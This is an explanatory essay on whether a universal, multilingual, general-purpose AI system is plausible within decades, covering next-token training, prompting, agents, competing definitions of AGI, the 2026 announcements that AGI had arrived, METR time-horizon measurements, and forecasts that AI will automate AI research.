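# Whether a universal, multilingual, general-purpose AI system is plausible within the next several decades

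## What a universal AI system would be, and how one model learns many tasks

A universal, multilingual, general-purpose AI system would be a single system that can do almost any task a person can do, in almost any language, without engineers having to build it separately for each task or language. Large parts of this already exist. As of December 2026, the same commercial chatbot can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and translate a letter. People disagree about how much of the rest will follow, and whether it will do so within several decades (by about 2050 to 2070).

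The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts for governments, calls an AI "general-purpose" if it can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one. Its examples include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules but cannot write a letter. A universal system would have to perform a much wider range of tasks than this definition requires.

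### Three measures and three grades of claim

Three measures matter, and a system can improve on one without improving on the others. The first is the range of tasks it can do. The second is how many of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak it can do them in. The third is how well it works without supervision, meaning how long a job a person can hand over and how much of the result that person then has to check. For example, if a system answers questions on every subject but gets one answer in ten wrong, its user has to check every answer.

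Claims about universal AI fall into three grades, according to how much they demand on each measure.

| Grade of claim | Tasks | Languages | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad competence | Much everyday work with text, code and images | The major languages | A person sets each task and checks the result |
| Human-level cognitive work | Most work that people do with their minds, at a professional's standard | The major languages | No more checking than a human colleague would need |
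| The strong version | Nearly all human work, physical work included | Nearly all of the world's languages | Reliable enough to do the job alone |

People who disagree about whether AI has arrived often have different rows in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to the middle row, though definitions vary considerably. The strong version combines two largely unrelated demands. A system could do all office work in fifty languages and still be unable to fold laundry, while a robot that folds laundry perfectly might understand instructions only in English.

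### One trained model for each task

For most of AI's history, each new task required a new program. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five in 2016, but it could only play Go. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), written by a study panel convened by Stanford University, observed that the method behind AlphaGo was general but the player it produced was not, and classed every leading AI application of the time as narrow.

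Software for language worked the same way. A company that wanted a translator, a summariser and a spam filter collected labelled examples for each, then trained and maintained three separate models. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) called such systems "narrow experts". Other researchers had tried to train one model on several tasks, but the two most ambitious attempts had covered 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and training goal. Radford and colleagues thought a general system might need hundreds or thousands of these pairs, and doubted that people could keep creating that many by hand.

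### Learning by predicting text

Developers can train one model to do many tasks without choosing the tasks in advance. They collect a very large body of mostly web text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then feed the beginning of a passage to a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from AI100, "book" should get a high probability after "I really enjoyed reading your", and "coffee" a low one. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. People don't have to label the data because the text already contains the correct next token.

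In symbols, the probability of a whole passage is the product of these single guesses:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here sₙ is the nth token, and the bar means "given". The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, lowers the average penalty. It takes weeks or months and an enormous amount of hardware. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used more than 100,000 specialised chips to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most leading models share a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the earlier tokens that matter most for predicting the next one, even when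 they are far back in the text.

Practice at guessing words can teach a model facts and skills because grammar alone reduces the penalty for wrong guesses only so far. A model cannot reliably put a high probability on the right word after "The capital of Australia is" unless its parameters somehow encode the fact. Other guesses require a skill, such as translation. The web pages that Radford and colleagues gathered included many passages in which a writer quotes some French and adds "which translates as", followed by the English. To predict that English well, a model has to translate the French. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform the tasks it met in ordinary writing "in order to better predict them".

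More formally, a system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the right output for the same paragraph could be a French translation or a summary, depending on the request. But people can write the task, input and output in sequence as one string of words. The general problem then becomes predicting the next token, and a perfect predictor of text would also do every task that the text contains.

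No real model predicts text perfectly, and in early experiments Radford and colleagues found that models learned much more slowly this way than from labelled examples. The argument also gives little reason to expect skill at tasks that people seldom write down, or in languages that they seldom write. Skill at those tasks and in those languages is what separates the strong version from the weaker grades.

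### Choosing the task with a prompt

Once the model is trained, a user selects a task by describing it in a prompt, which may include worked examples. Textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) call this "in-context learning", because the model learns the task from the prompt while its parameters stay fixed.

Suppose a clinic manager in Nairobi pastes a Swahili notice about a new vaccination schedule into a chatbot and asks for an English translation. She then asks for a three-sentence summary for her staff, and for a short program that reads a list of birth dates and prints the names of the children due for a dose. The same model handles all three requests without being retrained or having anything new installed, because changing the prompt changes which continuations are probable.

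The first broad evidence that this could work came from GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of web text, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). When Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 wrote a summary. When they listed English sentences with their French translations and then added a new English sentence, it tried to translate that sentence into French. The results were poor. The summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Translation from French scored 11.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. Still, it was surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, because the researchers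 had filtered out pages in other languages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with much the same design and 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one worked example ("one-shot") and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On translation from French, it scored 21.2, 33.7 and 39.2 BLEU respectively. Fine-tuning, the older practice of training a model further on one task, had needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot GPT-3 nevertheless beat the fine-tuned systems on one set of trivia questions. However, it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its translations into Romanian were also far worse than those of earlier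 systems, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was its tokens, which OpenAI had designed for almost entirely English text.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey from Stanford, attributed the new behaviour to scale and described it as mostly absent in GPT-2. Scale probably explains most of the change, because Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3 and found that scores rose fairly smoothly with size. For translation, the training data also mattered. OpenAI had stopped filtering out other languages, which now made up 7% of the words, so GPT-3 was trained on far more French than GPT-2. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. A universal system would need to learn new tasks from the prompt at least some of the time.

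### From predictor to assistant to agent

A model that has only been pretrained is an awkward assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it instructions paired with good responses, and it learns to answer instructions through the same next-token prediction used in pretraining.

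In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For some tasks, people compare answers and the model is rewarded for the ones they prefer. For others, a program can check the result, for instance by running the code that the model wrote or comparing a sum with the known answer. Automatic checks are easy to repeat, which helps explain why recent gains have been so large in mathematics and programming. Much human work can't be checked this way, for example how well a teacher handles a quarrel.

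Developers also use this stage to train models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube", while one that wrote out its reasoning first rejected a pencil and a candle before arriving at a coffee bean. According to the report, by the start of 2026 improvements were coming increasingly from this kind of further training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from size alone.

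A model by itself only produces output such as text, and ordinary software around it turns that output into action. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as to search the web or run code, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. A model that repeats this loop over many steps to reach a goal is an agent. Because of this loop, the question is more about a universal *system* than a universal model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models of different sizes with web access and other tools, and users don't need to notice which model produced a response.

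### Leading models in December 2026

Developers still use this recipe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits that model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes the model's successor as a single model for slides, spreadsheets, legal and financial documents, code, websites and scientific analysis. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that its model can work for days on loosely defined engineering tasks and direct hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

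These accounts come from the companies selling the systems, but they show how quickly AI has advanced. The safety report, whose evidence stops before December 2025, said that AI could not independently complete projects lasting several days, do household work with robots, or perform equally well in languages with far less digital text than English. Progress on the last two has been slower, and Anthropic gives only a simulated test for robotics. Performance is uneven even on computer work. Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an agent completes real freelance projects to a professional's standard. AI systems are therefore already broadly competent in major languages, and the disagreement is about the two higher grades.

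Some people think AI has already passed the threshold that matters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the GPT-6 Astra press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported. Others expect the remaining gaps to close within a few years, as training runs grow and AI does more of the work of improving AI. A more cautious group thinks reliability and physical skill will take a decade or more, or will require methods nobody has invented yet. The AI100 panel similarly suspected in 2021 that general intelligence might never come without closer ties to the physical world. A fourth group rejects the goal, either because they believe no single system could be universal or because they think many specialised systems would serve people better.

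## The view that such a system already exists

People who think general AI already exists usually distinguish the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them. They believe that systems could already do a wide enough range several years ago, and that most of the progress since then has been in quality.

### Language as the way into other tasks

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, published an early statement of this view, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which dates from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than any computer today, but people could program it for many kinds of calculation, and later machines improved on it.

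Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the models were general in five respects: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input they handle (such as images and sound), the languages they use, and their ability to take up a new task from a prompt. They thought prompting especially important because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training text to any task that a user can describe. They claimed only "dozens" of languages, though the models could translate between some pairs without any example translations in the training data. Their main claim was that the models were competent at nearly any "information task" that people can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in words and measure the result. They acknowledged that manual labour was still a major challenge.

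Agüera y Arcas now makes the bolder claim that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser set out the reasoning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026. Once a model has learned about the world by predicting text, people can ask it for anything they can put into words, so the list of possible tasks is open-ended. The model can use other software for tasks it does poorly.

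Evidence from humans complicates this argument. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do maths, play chess and compose music, so their reasoning is separate from language. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division. He may well be right, but the argument still supports only a claim about breadth. He treats level of ability as a separate matter, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A model that had mastered only English would also pass his test. Nor does being able to describe a physical task, such as plastering a wall, mean that a system can do it.

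### The comparison with individual people

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to data science, argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they wanted to judge machines on the same kind of evidence that people accept about one another.

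Chen and colleagues sorted that evidence into three tiers. The "Turing-test" tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. (In a 2025 test at the University of California San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.) The expert tier covers gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judged that leading models had reached the expert tier.

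Much of the comment argued that certain requirements for intelligence were unfair. It held that making things up should not disqualify models, since people have false memories too. Nor should lacking a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. It also argued that a machine should not have to do every cognitive task, since no individual can.

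Chen and colleagues' account of general intelligence is reasonable, but it doesn't help the case for a universal system, which would need the mastery they treat as unnecessary. Such a system would have to stand in for a whole population of specialists, not just match one versatile person. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written in reply to their comment, makes the related objection that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

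Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject the conclusion in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that benchmarks can't establish this, partly because developers train models on similar material. They also doubt that behaviour is good evidence of the process that produces it. Pigeons can learn to recognise which photographs contain people, even among photographs they have never seen, but this does not show that they reason abstractly. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, language models often agreed with human raters, but gave confident answers where people withheld judgment because there was little evidence.

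Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had answered part of this in 2023, arguing that a system that passes a good test should count as intelligent however it works, and that a bad test should be improved. The news experiment is harder to dismiss, because a system that reaches the right answers by a different route may fail where a person would not. The essay concedes a similar point about exams, which is that a person who passes a medical exam is probably competent at much else, while a model that passes may not be. Other parts of the *Rumors* reply are out of date. It listed long tasks among the things models struggle with, but by November Anthropic was reporting engineering work that lasted for days.

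### The announcements of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era", but he qualified the claim. Axios reported that he said AGI "might be about this model" and left users to decide whether it met their definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives his firmer personal view: "I think we're there". Earlier in the year he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", in an interview that R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes.

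Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman linked the new era to computer use. Engineers have had to write a connector for each program they want a model to operate, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him calling this the bottleneck. Astra can instead fill in forms and move between web pages itself. This is probably the most important part of the announcement for a universal system, because it removes one more thing that people had to build separately for each task.

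Astra's scores are good but well below 100%. According to Business Standard, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition. Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and Huang promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He had declared AGI twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. R&D World noted that in March his test was whether AI could create a company worth $1 billion,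 and that he still put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the reply to *Nature*, accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat", Business Today reported.

On the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor gauge and that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a better one. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each percentage point of extra growth should add about a point to real rates, so growth of 10% would put them near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, but Astra added little. This is stronger evidence about the growth investors expect than about what the model can do, because businesses may take years to put a capable system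 to use.

### Four definitions, and whether current models meet them

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition includes physical work, so a system confined to a computer would have to outperform people at nearly all other work to reach "most". OpenAI's own test, GDPval, uses tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the company published no GDPval score for Astra at the launch. This doesn't show that Astra performed badly, but it leaves the claim that Astra meets the charter's definition without its most relevant evidence.

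Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. Higher levels require a system to outperform 90%, 99% and 100% of skilled adults. The paper rates the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging. It grades autonomy separately, from a tool under a person's full control to a fully autonomous agent, so a capable model can rank high even if someone supervises every step.

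A numerical score came in October 2025 from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they adapt tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Each domain counts for a tenth of the total:

AGI score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) / 10

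Here each d is the score in one domain, from 0 to 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models did well in domains that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. With equal weights, a model that stored no long-term memories could score at most 90%. The project's website lists no score for any model after GPT-5. A late-2026 model would almost certainly score above 57%, but it is unclear by how much.

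The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. The definition doesn't mention human ability. Lawmakers needed it to settle which companies have legal duties, so they made it easy to meet. GPT-3 would probably have met it in 2020.

| Definition | Languages | Physical work | Autonomy | Does a late-2026 model meet it? |
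|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No number given | Counts as work | High | Not shown, and the scores on office tasks suggest not |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | No number given | Left out | Graded separately | Plausibly, but there is no agreed test of the whole range |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One is enough | Left out | Not scored directly | Unknown |
| EU AI Act | No number given | Not required | Not required | Yes |

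A system that works only in English could therefore meet any of these definitions. It could meet three of them without any physical skill.

### Objections and replies

Days before OpenAI launched its Astra model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that AGI was a very poorly defined term at best, and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". His remarks appear in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

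The term AGI once had financial consequences for OpenAI. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate $100 billion in profit. From October 2025, a panel of experts would have had to verify any claim of AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In April 2026 the companies rewrote the deal so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments no longer depended on its technical progress, Tech Trenches notes. By September, declaring AGI would not have changed those payments. Altman's remark is a good reason to discount bare announcements such as Huang's. It is a weaker objection to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who had asked for a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a single verdict.

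Marcus wants to see specific tasks done. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, he bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks, such as following a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases. The other four are at the limits of what the most proficient humans can do, and include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Business Today reported that Marcus says Astra can do one or two of the ten.

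Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this, since a system that could do every listed task within reach of ordinary adults and experts would score six, and would still need two feats at the limit of human ability to reach eight. The definition Marcus co-wrote with Hendrycks and others also requires only that a system match a well-educated adult. But the reply doesn't address the easier tasks. If Marcus's own count is right, Astra fails at least two of the four that an ordinary adult might manage, though the bet leaves the final decision to a panel of judges.

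He also warns against inferring general ability from success in mathematics, where developers have automatic checks and, as he adds in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, software that can generate endless practice problems. Astra also improved on its predecessor at operating a computer, but its scores on office work are much lower than its 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

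Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how much data and computing power the models use. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn better from it. Chen and colleagues answer that efficiency may result from general intelligence but doesn't define it. That seems right, since nobody judges a translator by how many books they had to read. But the objection matters in practice for a universal system, because a method that needs the whole internet to learn English may have little to work with in a language that hardly appears there.

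Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, thinks creativity is still missing. He has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. This is a strange standard for general intelligence, because most people can't do what a leading AI researcher does. Brockman also pointed out at the launch that models are now solving mathematics problems that had been open for a century. Creativity matters more to the strong version, which would have to cover the work of composers and inventors.

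### The grade of claim this view establishes

The case for broad competence is convincing, and even Marcus (2026) called Astra "pretty impressive" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. The case for human-level cognitive work is less clear. The best models meet a professional's standard at many individual tasks, but they still need more checking than a human colleague would. When a model scores 41.4% on whole workflows, its user has to find out where it went wrong, and Claude Fable 5.2's similar score on freelance projects suggests that later models have the same problem. Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an older model, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

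Most of these people claim less than the strong version. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their case to information tasks, and Chen and colleagues argued against requiring a body or universal mastery. Even Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet, and none of them required competence in thousands of languages.

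## The view that it will arrive within a few years

Many people who think today's systems fall short of AGI expect them to get there within a few years, mainly because of the rate of progress. In their view, more computing power and better training will keep improving the models, which will complete longer tasks without help. Once those tasks are long enough, AI can do much of the work of AI research, and the faster research will produce whatever is still missing. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the expected order, in which AI automates its own software research and then most digital and physical work.

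Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that he expected AGI by 2029 or 2030, NDTV reported. According to the same article, Sam Altman thinks it could come as early as 2028, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI that is better than people at almost everything to arrive not much later than 2027. Anthropic itself has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called the prediction too vague and argued that it would probably fail.

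Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, as Buntz reported in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*.

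Company heads have an interest in sounding optimistic, but that can't fully explain the view, because some of the earliest predicted dates come from people who want companies to stop or slow down.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

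METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time people need for a task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

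A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown from seconds to hours. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 managed 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR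 had. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models of December 2026 almost certainly exceed 16 hours.

### What the doubling time does to the date

Suppose we want to know when a model will have a horizon of 2,000 hours, which is about one person's working year. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167. If it doubles every d days, the wait is:

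d × log₂(2,000 / 12) = d × 7.4

METR (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend line starts. Counting from February 2026, they lead to very different dates.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | November 2027 |

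The choice of trend line alone moves the date by more than two years. With a doubling time of 131 days, lowering the starting point from 66 hours to 5 hours also moves the date from November 2027 to March 2029.

The fastest trend line may be unreliable. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing, because companies can't keep multiplying that share. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and trend lines that start with GPT-4 include the easier gain.

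But growth has stayed fast beyond it. METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, the horizon was doubling about every 100 days, and even the low estimate of 5 hours gives a doubling time of about 150 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A doubling time of around four months is probably the best guess for recent years. That pace may not last, because spending on chips and researchers probably can't keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030.

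### Test tasks and real work

A 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't mean that a model could replace an employee for a year. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone already on the project. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents and rarely punish mistakes, and concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers.

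That goes too far, but data from real work does show a large gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This implies a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, while METR had already put an older model at 12 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening.

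OpenAI's figures support Naam's view of how capable agents are more than his view of how fast they are improving. In October, its agents completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long. At that rate of success, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth between June and October in the length of tasks that agents can complete with 80% reliability. That standard is more relevant for a system that has to work without supervision, though it is still low.

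In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress on checkable tasks remained exponential, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

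### AI that does AI research

Forecasts that such a system will arrive within a few years depend heavily on AI speeding up its own development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had reluctantly come to expect AI research to be automated from end to end.

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from his company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. METR tracked a score that combines many tests, most of which have answers that a program can check. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how hard the tests are gave estimates from 1.1 to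 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez explains the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one). Faster growth in computing power didn't account for the change. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but couldn't explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80% figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The acceleration itself is fairly well supported, but the share due to AI is much less so.

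Other tests distinguish the parts of research that AI does well from those it doesn't. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), reports preliminary results from a P-Zero Research evaluation of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable results.

Models did less well when METR set six of them to work on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved on an already optimised version by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original. Stronger models have come out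 since.

OpenAI's data shows the same unevenness in everyday research. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. AI is probably already speeding up research a good deal by doing more of the labour, while people still supply most of the new ideas.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked out the argument in the most detail. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The scenario was faster than the authors' median forecasts, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance of this happening.

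The group's later model begins with the "automated coder", AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then estimates how quickly automation would lead to stronger systems. At first, the model used METR's horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better software, an automated coder would need. Lifland and colleagues, who work on the model, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

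In August 2026 they added two other inputs, the leading company's revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up its programmers. They prefer uplift. In the simple version of the method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

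The current uplift is disputed. Anthropic's staff estimated it at about 4 on average, while a METR study found it was between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts several times. When *AI 2027* appeared, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder, was 2030. By December 2025, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in late 2029 and Lifland in early 2032. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and Lifland moved his to mid-2030 (AI Productivity, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*, 2026). The August update brought the dates only slightly closer.

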